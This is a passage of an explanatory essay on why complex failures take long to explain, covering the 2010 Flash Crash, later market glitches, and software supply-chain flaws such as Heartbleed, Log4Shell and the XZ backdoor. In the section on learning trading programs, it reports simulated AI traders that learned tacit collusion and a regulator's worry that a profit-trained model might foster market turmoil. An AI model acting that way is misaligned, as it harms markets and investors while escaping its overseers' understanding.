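The full report followed on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The agencies concluded that a large, badly designed sale had hit a market with nervous traders and too few buyers. They took just under five months, about as long as investigators had needed to explain the Comet. Nobody can rerun an afternoon of trading the way the Comet's investigators could put an aircraft in a tank and make it fail again. People outside the firms involved have also never seen most of the programs that took part.

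Euromoney's *Securities trading* described how traders doubted the report from the start. Critics pointed out that 75,000 contracts were less than 2% of the day's E-mini volume. The data company Nanex argued that Waddell & Reed's program had only posted offers and waited for buyers, so it could not have driven the price down. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later obtained Waddell & Reed's records and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. Nanex was therefore wrong about how the program traded, but it remained unclear how much damage the orders did.

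### Did high-frequency traders behave differently?

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every completed E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. All four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the agencies had relied partly on an early version of their study, so its agreement with the official timeline is not independent confirmation.

They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded regularly but held very little, both during the day and at the end of it. They called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. For each group, they then estimated how its holdings changed from second to second:

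change in holdings = a + b × (previous change) + c × (previous holdings) + Σ βᵢ × (price change *i* seconds ago), with *i* from 0 to 20.

If a group had changed its behaviour in the crash, these coefficients should have changed too. They changed for market makers, but for high-frequency traders all but one stayed statistically the same while the price was falling.

The high-frequency traders' usual behaviour, which had caused no trouble on Wednesday, did not help on Thursday, when somebody needed to hold a great many contracts for a few minutes. A textbook market maker buys when the price drops, but these traders tended to buy as it rose and sell as it fell, on ordinary days as well. They were also very good at acting first. They normally did 34% of the buying that accepted an existing offer, but 58% of it in the last 100 contracts before the price went up, and only 15% in the first 100 afterwards.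 Between them, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, which was small next to an order for 75,000.

The result is weaker than it may sound. The falling phase lasted about 800 seconds, and the worst of it less than 300, so a brief change in behaviour near the end could easily disappear in the average. Just before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts as the price dropped sharply. Kirilenko and colleagues did not claim to show cause and effect. Their data also covered only completed trades, so it left out nearly all of the enormous orders placed by the next suspect, which hardly ever became trades.

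### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, that is, placing orders he meant to cancel, to mislead other traders. He had adapted an ordinary trading program to place four to six very large sell orders at once, each at least three or four price levels above the best asking price. When the market moved, the program moved the orders too, so other traders could see them but would seldom trade against them.

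The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) says that Sarao's orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the E-mini book on 6 May. His program changed those orders more than 81,000 times that day, and other traders bought only 81 contracts from them. The criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, put his profit for the day at $879,018.

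The agencies' long 2010 report did not mention Sarao. In the first weeks of their investigation, CFTC staff concentrated on the accounts with the largest holdings, and his did not stand out because his orders rarely turned into trades. But the exchange had contacted him as early as 2009, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015).

It is much less clear whether he helped cause the crash than whether he broke the law. According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, the government's expert, Terrence Hendershott, concluded that the program contributed to the order imbalance that regulators had blamed for the shortage of buyers. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested that idea and rejected it in *The Flash Crash*, a separate study with the same main title.

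Their data included every visible order at the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini book, completed or not, timed to the millisecond. Before the crash, sell orders far outnumbered buy orders only deep in the book, where Sarao's program placed its orders. At the four best prices, the two sides were fairly balanced. Aldrich and colleagues then used data from 34 trading days to measure how well an imbalance at each depth predicted the price over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 sell contracts, a typical set of Sarao's orders, lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). In the crash, the price fell about 500 basis points, some 37,000 times as much. Even the small effect they found was statistically significant only if they included the day of the crash.

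An average over mostly calm days may understate how much two hours of huge orders can affect frightened traders. Aldrich and colleagues accept that some programs could have reacted to orders deep in the order book, and that nobody can now disprove it. But Sarao cancelled the orders at 2:40, a minute or two before the steep fall began, which counts against the government's case.

Aldrich and colleagues thought Waddell & Reed's sale, together with the nervous market, was enough to explain the crash. Their new finding was that reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that follows the S&P 500, began arriving late at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began marking these reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have pulled out because they could not trust the prices they saw, and come back once they knew which ones were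 stale. Or the frantic trading may have delayed the reports. Aldrich and colleagues called the finding preliminary.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a separate settlement with the CFTC, he agreed to pay more than $38 million and admitted contributing to the imbalance. His admissions are good evidence of what he did, but he could not have known what the market would have done without him. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that a judge sentenced him that year to a year of home detention rather than prison, partly because he had helped prosecutors catch other traders. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* noted at the time that people still disagreed about how much his trading had mattered.

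Most researchers agree on the outline of the crash. No news explains it. It began in the E-mini, where one investor sold very quickly and the usual intermediaries would not hold enough to absorb the sale. Arbitrage traders then carried the fall into shares by buying cheap futures and selling the equivalent stocks. Researchers still disagree about how much to blame the high-frequency traders, Sarao or the late price reports. The incident lag was therefore five months for a rough account and is already more than 16 years for a full one.

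### Trading halts and price bands

Regulators acted without waiting for any of this. In June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a trial of automatic halts for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 rose or fell by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. By December the exchanges had also banned stub quotes. That ban required a little understanding of the crash, because someone first had to work out that the one-cent prices came from stub quotes.

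In 2013 exchanges began replacing these halts with price bands. Exchanges refuse trades at prices too far from the share's average over the previous five minutes. For most large shares, the limit is 5% during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

Like a boiler's safety valve, a price band limits the damage from a fault without anyone having to know whether the cause was a typing error, a spoofer or a careless sale. But people who install one without understanding the system can't easily predict its other effects. On 24 August 2015, when share prices plunged at the opening, price bands triggered 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were funds that hold a basket of shares. Market makers could not tell what a fund was worth while some of its shares were halted, so they stayed away, and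 some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

Even the five-second pause of 2010, usually credited with ending the crash, may have had mixed effects. Aldrich and colleagues found that buy and sell orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange normally shifted seven or eight milliseconds after a change in the price of E-mini futures in Chicago. After the pause, this link disappeared for almost ten minutes, and the largest price gaps between SPY and the E-mini occurred during that time. The researchers suspect that the traders who normally keep the two prices in line had reached their risk limits. The price did begin to recover at the moment of the pause, but with only one crash to study, it is hard to say whether the pause caused the recovery.

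### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Regulators have taken far longer to collect the data needed to explain a crash than to learn how to interrupt one. On 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database that would track every order in US shares and options from the moment a customer placed it until it was filled or cancelled. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012, after relaxing the reporting deadline from real time to the following morning. It did not approve the exchanges' plan for building the database until November 2016. The exchanges' first contractor missed its deadline, and in 2019 they replaced it with FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the proposal.

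The SEC soon used the CAT to investigate a surge in GameStop's share price. In January 2021, shares in the struggling chain of video game shops rose more than tenfold in about two weeks. Many people thought that investors who had bet against the company were driving up the price by buying shares to limit their losses. SEC staff looked at who was buying and reported that October that these investors had made only a small part of the purchases, and that the price had stayed high after most of them had finished buying. In 2010, the staff would first have had to gather records from each firm.

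Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* reported that by 2025 the exchanges and brokers had spent more than $500 million building the database, that it was still incomplete, and that running it cost nearly $200 million a year. Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025) put the annual cost at $250 million. The SEC had allowed exchanges to pass the full cost to brokers, but had not updated its economic analysis after changing who would pay. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association sued. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) explained that on 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement as "arbitrary and capricious" but allowed the database to remain.

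The SEC then adopted a two-year arrangement that splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. In February 2026 the SEC refused Citadel's request to immediately stop the operators from spending money collected under the old arrangement (Corso, 2026, *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*). Citadel and the association returned to the same court to challenge another SEC order, and in May the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, filed a brief supporting them.

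On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the database. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reported that Congress would pay for it, and the 29 exchanges and associations that now run it would only have to send in their data. Citadel, Nasdaq and FINRA all favour public funding. Sixteen years after the crash, the SEC is still deciding who should own and pay for the records, and it is taking comments until 25 January 2027.

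The database also has two gaps that matter for explaining another crash like that of 2010. The first is that it covers shares and options but not futures, so it leaves out the E-mini, where the crash began. Somebody would have to combine the SEC's data with the CFTC's separate futures records. The second gap is imprecise timing. Under the November proposal, firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two firms' clocks could differ by 100 milliseconds. A price change in Chicago can move orders on Nasdaq in less than 10 milliseconds, so the records could show an effect before its cause. Aldrich and colleagues think millisecond data are necessary for judging causes in such fast markets.

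### Have later failures been easier to explain?

Whether regulators' understanding kept up depends mostly on whether one organisation's software was at fault. In the summer of 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, set out to install new software on eight servers, but a technician forgot one. On 1 August a setting meant for the new software started an old function on that server, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's request, but Knight had since moved the code that kept count, so it kept sending them. In 45 minutes Knight sent millions of orders and traded 397 million shares while trying to fill 212 requests. It lost more than $460 million.

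Knight knew the same day that its own software was to blame, but not which part. Its engineers guessed that the new code was faulty and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers send bad orders too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails containing an error message that included the old function's name, but nobody acted on them. The SEC published a full account in October 2013, more than 14 months later, and it is so specific that hardly anyone disputes it.

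A failure on 3 June 2024 took less time to explain. Shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, appeared to fall from more than $600,000 to $185.10, and exchanges halted about 40 stocks. The cause was a fault in a safeguard, the system that calculates price bands for the New York Stock Exchange. Its operators traced the fault to a software update within hours and restored the previous version. The exchange cancelled the mistaken Berkshire trades that day.

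Regulators did worse with the US Treasury market, where investors trade the government's debt. On 15 October 2014, between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year Treasury notes dropped 16 basis points and then rebounded. Such a move in so short a time, with no obvious trigger, was "unprecedented in the recent history of the Treasury market", according to the joint staff report from the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2015) and four other agencies.

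The report took nine months, four more than the one on the 2010 crash. The Federal Reserve's *Release of joint staff report on October 15, 2014* (2015) listed a change in investors' appetite for risk and a shrinking order book among the conditions that probably contributed. But the analysis "did not reveal a clear, single cause", according to a passage quoted by the law firm Proskauer. The following February, JPMorgan analysts argued that the trouble had started in the bonds themselves, while most people with a view blamed the futures market, according to ThinkAdvisor's *JPMorgan has new theory about what really caused the flash rally* (2016). A later post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, still described the move as having no clear cause.

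As in 2010, the missing data came afterwards. FINRA began requiring brokers to report Treasury trades in July 2017, according to Liberty Street Economics (2019). The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* pointed out that in 2020 the company that owns the Chicago futures exchange could see most Treasury trading in both bonds and futures, but no regulator could.

Four events are too few to show a trend, and the short and long lags come from different kinds of failure. Knight's engineers and the operators of the price bands could look at their own code. In 2010 and 2014, however, every program may have worked as its owner intended. When one firm's trade changes another's decision within milliseconds, no single firm can explain the whole event.

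### Thousands of tiny crashes

Most sudden price jumps are too brief for a person to notice. In 2013 the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 of them in US shares between 2006 and early 2011, about 14 every trading day. They counted a jump if the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within a second and a half.

Johnson and colleagues found that for jumps shorter than about a second, the pattern of large and small jumps no longer matched the one common in slower markets. A person needs about that long to notice a danger and react. The researchers therefore proposed that below this limit, markets become an ecology of machines, in which many programs share a few strategies and crowd into the same trade. They also found that the jumps were especially common in bank shares in the run-up to the 2008 crisis, and suggested that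 the two might be linked.

Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon had offered a more ordinary explanation in 2012. They studied the jumps in the four most volatile months of the same period and found that "intermarket sweep orders" set off most of them. US rules generally stop an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is showing, but it can fill a sweep order at once because the trader takes responsibility for the better prices elsewhere. The rules protect only the best price on each exchange, so a big sweep order can use up that price and then run through worse and worse prices on one exchange, even though there are better offers just behind the best one on another.

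In Golub and colleagues' account, one impatient trader and a badly drafted rule can cause a jump, so the SEC could prevent many jumps by changing the rule. That would not be enough if Johnson and colleagues are right that the jumps come from the way the programs interact. Golub and colleagues have the more direct evidence, because trade records identify sweep orders, while Johnson and colleagues inferred from the shape of a distribution that many programs were involved. But a sweep order shows only how a jump began. It doesn't explain why there were so few other orders for it to trade against, and market makers' programs may have cancelled theirs just before.

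Neither team knew which accounts had placed the orders. A 2018 study by Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues used Nasdaq records that marked which trades involved high-frequency firms. In the most extreme ten-second price moves, these firms on average traded against the move and so dampened it. But when several shares jumped at once, the firms tended to trade in the same direction as the jumps. This is evidence against the idea that fast traders usually cause extreme price moves, but it fits the worry that they are least helpful in a market-wide crash.

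Similarly, the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that automated trading as a whole had improved markets by many measures in normal conditions, but that some types may worsen periods of unusual stress.

### Trading programs that learn

Knight's disaster could be explained because people had written the code and could read it. Firms now also use machine learning in trading, and regulators have begun to ask what happens when a firm can't explain its own program's trades. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of British financial firms that used AI said they only partly understood it, and 34% said they understood it completely. Firms often said their understanding was partial because they had bought the model from somebody else.

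In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that if many firms rely on similar AI models or data, they may take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis, as already happens with a few human strategies. It also raised a newer concern, that a model trained on its profits might learn that it makes more money when markets are in turmoil and then act in ways that make turmoil more likely, without anyone intending it.

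That worry is still mostly theoretical, but a related one has some experimental support. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji built a simulated market and let trading programs learn in it by trial and error. The programs learned to trade less aggressively than they would have if they were competing, and so shared larger profits, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. In some of the simulations they held back because an aggressive trade would make the others compete harder. In others they had learned badly, avoiding aggressive trades after a few unlucky results. These simulated markets are far simpler than real ones, with a handful of programs and one asset.

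Such behaviour is also a problem for the law, because US law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it. Prosecutors could show Sarao's intent because he had asked for a program that did this and had written emails about his trading. If a program learns to place and cancel orders because doing so is profitable, there may be no such request. A supervisor would have to judge the program by its pattern of orders or find a way to learn what it is doing from its internal workings.

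Supervisors also don't know how common such programs are. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI use in finance and lacked good data on it. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority for waiting to see what AI would do to the financial system. The committee wanted the two regulators to run stress tests of how banks and markets would cope with a shock caused by AI.

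## Do the people who run software know what it contains?

Many of the British financial firms that only partly understood their AI said they had bought it from an outside supplier. Ordinary software has the same problem, because most of the code in a modern program comes from people its owner doesn't know.

A programmer who needs to read a spreadsheet or encrypt a password rarely writes the code for it. Someone has usually already published it as open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change. Programmers download this code as packages from large public collections, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and Maven Central for Java. A package that a program needs in order to run is called a dependency. Packages have dependencies of their own, and all this outside code, with the tools and people behind it, makes up the software supply chain.

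Unlike lithium or paracetamol, software has no undiscovered mechanism. Anyone with the source code can read every line, and the computer follows those lines exactly. But usually nobody has read them all. Each package may have an author who can explain it, so the share of packages that somebody understands can be high even though nobody can explain the whole program.

### How eight packages become 127

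Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, describes a typical Java project whose programmers chose eight packages. When they install the project, they get 127:

```
Java project
├── web package          brings in 47 more
├── database package     brings in 38 more
└── six other packages   bring in about 34 more
```

The web package brings in other packages, including a web server and a tool for reading data, because its developers also used existing code. The project's programmers did not choose these packages and may never learn their names.

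The total grows quickly because each dependency can have several of its own. Suppose every package needed three others and no two packages shared any. Three direct dependencies would bring in 9 more packages, those would bring in 27, and those 81, for a total of 117 packages that nobody on the project chose. Real packages share many dependencies and some have none, so real projects don't follow this pattern exactly.

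In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in npm, which was already the largest such collection. The average package had 1.3 direct dependencies in 2011 and 2.8 in 2018, and that small increase pushed the number of indirect dependencies to about 80. Anyone who installed an average package was also trusting 39 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. npm did not check new versions systematically, and each package ran with all the powers of the program that used it. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that someone who controlled the accounts of 20 well-chosen maintainers could have reached more than half of npm.

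More recent studies disagree about the size of the trees, mostly because they count differently.

| Study | Packages studied | Direct dependencies (average) | Indirect dependencies (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | All of npm, 2018 | 2.8 | about 80 |
| Arafat | 50 popular npm packages | 30.9 | 52.8 |
| Arafat | 50 popular Maven projects | 5.4 | 74.9 |
| Arafat | 50 popular PyPI packages | 4.2 | 6.1 |
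| *PyPitfall* | 378,573 PyPI packages | 2.6 | 129.6, counting repeats |

The large figure in *PyPitfall* (2025) includes repeat appearances of a package in the same dependency tree. One packaging tool appears 7.3 million times, or about 19 times for every package in the study. Arafat concludes that Java projects have the most indirect dependencies per direct one, contrary to the common belief that npm is the worst. But the npm count includes development tools and the Java count apparently doesn't, which makes the comparison less fair.

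Finished applications contain far more open-source components than single packages do. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) covers 947 commercial codebases that the company audited between November 2024 and October 2025. The average application had 1,180 open-source components, up from 911 in the previous report, and only 2% of the codebases had no open-source code. The sample isn't random, because Black Duck sells these audits and its customers often order them before buying another company.

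The median codebase had 21,672 files. Spending five minutes on each would take one person about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, and many of the packages would have changed by then.

Usually nobody needs to read all the code. Programmers can rely on a package's documentation and check that the package gives the right results, which is another form of outcome testing. This catches mistakes that show up in normal use, but it is much worse at catching behaviour that appears only when somebody sends the program unusual input, as attackers do.

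### Flaws that anyone could have read

OpenSSL is a free package that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. A programmer accidentally added a serious flaw to it on New Year's Eve 2011, according to the Pew Research Center. When two computers have a secure connection, one can test that it still works by sending a short message for the other to send back. The sender also states how long the message is, and OpenSSL didn't check that this length was correct. A computer could send one word, claim it was thousands of letters long, and get back the word along with whatever was next to it in the other computer's memory, possibly including passwords.

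The flaw, known as Heartbleed, became public in April 2014, two years and three months after it entered OpenSSL's code. *The Matter of Heartbleed* says the flaw exposed up to half of all popular secure websites. Another OpenSSL developer had reviewed the change and missed the mistake. The project had only one full-time developer at the time and received around $2,000 a year in donations.

Open-source programmers like to quote Eric Raymond's line that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Heartbleed is a poor example because hardly anyone was looking at the code, even though it was open to everyone. Once someone did look, the flaw took almost no time to explain and only a few lines of code to fix. The incident lag was therefore short, although the flaw had gone unnoticed for years.

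Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, went unnoticed for much longer, eight years and four months. Log4j is a Java package that keeps a record of what a program does. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) traces the flaw to July 2013, when the project's volunteers accepted a contributor's feature that looked up data without checking where it came from. An attacker could take control of the computer by getting the right text into the record, for instance by typing it into a form. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the problem on 24 November 2021.

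The board concluded that an experienced security reviewer could have caught the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers didn't have one. The developers said that automated security tests would not have found it. Two researchers explained at a security conference in 2016 how attackers could misuse the same Java lookup system, but few people seem to have asked which packages relied on it.

The volunteers released a fix on 10 December 2021. Everyone who used Log4j then had to find their copies, and many did not know they had any, because it had come inside another product. There was no list of users to notify. Google engineers estimated that month that the flaw affected more than 35,000 Java packages, and that in over 80% of them it was more than one level down the dependency tree. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about 16 years of work for one person. The board does not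 separate time spent searching from time spent on repairs, but it found that the organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j.

The damage was smaller than many experts had feared. By July 2022 the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, though reporting was mostly voluntary. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

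In the third case, someone planted the flaw on purpose. XZ Utils is a data compression package that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years as a helpful contributor and eventually became a maintainer. Jia Tan then hid a backdoor in the package that would have let the attacker into other people's computers. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two affected releases to late February and 9 March 2024.

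Andres Freund, a database engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in xz about five weeks after the first compromised release. He had noticed that logins to a test machine were using too much computing power, and that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of the previous 0.3. In his announcement, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he wrote that he was "*not* a security researcher." Most versions of Linux had not yet distributed the new release to ordinary users. The Intercept (2024) credits him with averting a large-scale catastrophe.

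Reading the code would have been of limited help. Part of the backdoor was in the finished releases but not in the public source code, and the attacker had disguised most of the rest as test data. The login program it attacked, OpenSSH, does not use XZ directly, but some versions of Linux modify OpenSSH to work with another component that depends on XZ. The backdoor also seemed to behave differently under inspection, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Freund found that it seemed to stay inactive when it detected certain tools that programmers use to examine software.

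Freund and the doctors who noticed thalidomide's effects both started from a measured result they couldn't explain, but Freund could inspect the software and trace the cause within weeks.

*Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) measured how long flaws usually last, which three famous cases can't show. It covered 1,517 known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) among the dependencies of about 1.08 million npm packages. The median time from the first release containing a flaw to its repair was four years and 11 months, so Heartbleed was repaired faster than the median and Log4Shell more slowly. The median time until a public database listed the flaw was a year longer. Severe flaws were not handled noticeably faster. These figures leave out flaws that nobody has found, so the true times are probably longer.

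More than a fifth of the npm packages depended on code with a known flaw. Some of these packages never run the faulty code, so Robinson and colleagues may overstate the danger. Just 23 flaws accounted for half the cases, which is encouraging because reading a few packages carefully would protect many users. Zimmermann and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2019. If npm had checked its 1,500 most relied-on packages, an average installation would have relied on a tenth as many unchecked packages.

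### The npm attacks of 2025

In September 2025 attackers tricked several npm maintainers into giving up their login details and published altered versions of their packages. The malicious code stole passwords and other credentials from anyone who installed it. If a victim also maintained packages, the code used the stolen credentials to publish infected versions of those packages, so it spread without further action by the attackers. The campaign, known as Shai-Hulud, affected more than 500 packages. According to Black Duck, a second wave in November affected nearly 800 and leaked more than 400,000 credentials.

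These attacks were noticed quickly because the programs spread themselves, but they did their damage within days, before most users could react. Installing new versions at once closes old flaws, and Robinson and colleagues blame slow updating for much of the exposure they measured. But the people who installed new versions at once were also the first to install Shai-Hulud. In September 2025 pnpm, a program for installing npm packages, added a setting that ignores any version younger than an age the user chooses, so the user relies on other people to try each version first.

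### The software bill of materials

After Log4Shell, many people proposed software bills of materials, or SBOMs, as a remedy. An SBOM is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Under the US government's 2021 minimum standard, it gives each component's name, version and supplier, and which other components it belongs to. When somebody announces a flaw in Log4j, a company with good SBOMs can search them instead of its computers.

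An SBOM lists the parts of a program but doesn't describe how they behave. In March 2024, a perfect SBOM would have listed the infected version of XZ without showing that anything was wrong with it. It would have become useful on the day Freund published his discovery. An SBOM also can't show whether a program ever runs the faulty part of a component, so suppliers need to publish that separately.

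The list may be incomplete as well. The usual way to make one is to read the files in which programmers declare their dependencies. Black Duck found 84% of open-source components by automated methods of this kind. It had to find the other 16% by matching fragments of code, examining compiled programs or checking by hand, because programmers had copied the code into their own or a supplier had included it without saying so. Black Duck has an interest in this result because it sells the deeper search, but other inventories have also fallen short. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having used one to find Log4j. The lists described components inconsistently, often left out version numbers, and did not work well with automatic tools.

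In a 2021 Linux Foundation survey, 47% of organisations said they were producing or using software bills of materials (SBOMs). These could include some organisations with a complete, searchable inventory and others that had never opened the file a supplier sent them.

Regulators have had more effect in particular industries. Since 2023, a company that wants the FDA to clear an internet-connected medical device has had to supply an SBOM. The agency will approve a pill with an unknown mechanism, but a pill's composition doesn't change after the trial. With a device such as an insulin pump, someone may discover a flaw in the software at any time, and the maker then has to know whether the device is affected.

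Elsewhere in the US government, the rules have loosened. President Biden ordered agencies in May 2021 to start asking for SBOMs, and in September 2022 the White House budget office required suppliers to sign a statement that they followed secure practices. In January 2026 the budget office, now under President Trump, withdrew that requirement, saying it put paperwork ahead of security. Each agency now decides for itself whether to ask for an SBOM. The Department of Homeland Security had already dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025.

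The European Union is moving the other way with its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products with software sold in the EU, from routers to toys. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. From 11 December 2027, they must also draw up an SBOM for each product, though they don't have to publish it.

The Act requires the list to cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies." For the Java project described above, a manufacturer could meet this minimum by listing eight of the 127 packages. Log4j was usually below the top level, as was XZ in the affected login program. Manufacturers can easily list more with ordinary tools, but a company that does only what the law requires could find it nearly as hard as it did with Log4Shell to tell whether its products contain a vulnerable package.

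### Can AI read what people haven't?

AI should help if the main problem is that nobody has time to read the code. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

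Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers, although it found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million worth of free use of the model. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much running them. One startup reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. That result is weaker than it may seem, because recognising a flaw in a passage that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in a large codebase.

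The most interesting case is curl, a data-transfer package on billions of devices. People had already checked it heavily, and its maintainers had reportedly used several other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the earlier tools were already very good. It may also mean that a well-maintained package can start to run out of flaws that such tools can find.

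The clearer improvement was in exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Defenders benefit too, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. Maintainers of open-source packages, who have little time, can then spend less of it on false alarms.

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users still had to direct the models and check what they found. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called Mythos a real technical advance but said governments had overreacted to it.

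Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they install the repair. Robinson and colleagues found that 83% of flaws in npm packages had a repair before the flaw became public, and they cite another study in which 96% of downloads with known flaws happened when a repaired version was available. AI may shorten the years a flaw goes unnoticed but do little to shorten the years people keep using the old version after the flaw is known. Those later years would also become more dangerous if attackers could use the same models to build attacks within hours.

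### Proving that code is correct

People who read code to look for flaws can't be sure they have found them all. Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee. A programmer specifies mathematically what the code should do, then writes a proof that it does so for every possible input, and a small, trusted program checks each step. OpenSSL's developers could have used this method to try to prove that the program never returned more data than it had received, and the proof would have failed because of the Heartbleed bug.

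The method is still rare because it takes so much work. In 2009 Australian researchers finished a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, which had about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took around 20 person-years, including the time to develop tools for it. But the method can prevent errors. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah used random programs to test compilers, which translate source code into instructions for the computer. They found errors in every compiler they tried, but none in the parts of the CompCert compiler that had been proved correct.

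AI can greatly reduce the work such proofs take. A model can try thousands of steps, and the checker rejects any proof with a mistake, so nobody has to trust the model. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on the proof language Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a popular compression package, in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

That proof covers only the property it states. Another programmer, Kiran Gopinathan, later used AI to look for errors in the new version. He found one in a part that nobody had proved anything about and another in Lean's own supporting software. Similarly, in 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 errors in three verified systems, all in the assumptions and connecting code around the proofs. A proof about XZ's source code would not have helped much either, because the attacker had put part of the backdoor only in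 the releases.

People also have to decide what the code should do and write it down, which is fairly easy for compression, where everyone agrees on the right answer, and much harder for a web browser or a payroll system. Someone who relies on a proof knows that the code has a certain property, but not necessarily why. That is enough for most purposes, and it is far more than anyone knows about most software today.

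### Code that no person wrote

Some people use AI to check old code, but many more use it to write new code. Black Duck reports that 67% of organisations use AI coding assistants. Of the companies that forbid them, 71% admit that their programmers use them anyway. The average number of files in a codebase rose by 74% in a year. Black Duck attributes part of this to AI, but its evidence is mainly that AI use increased at about the same time. The median rose by only 35%, so a few very large codebases account for much of the rise in the average.

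More code is harder to keep track of, whoever writes it. But AI now lets a programmer add a feature without ever having figured out how it works. In a survey of more than 1,100 programmers that Sonar published in January 2026, 96% said they did not fully trust AI-written code to be correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in such findings.

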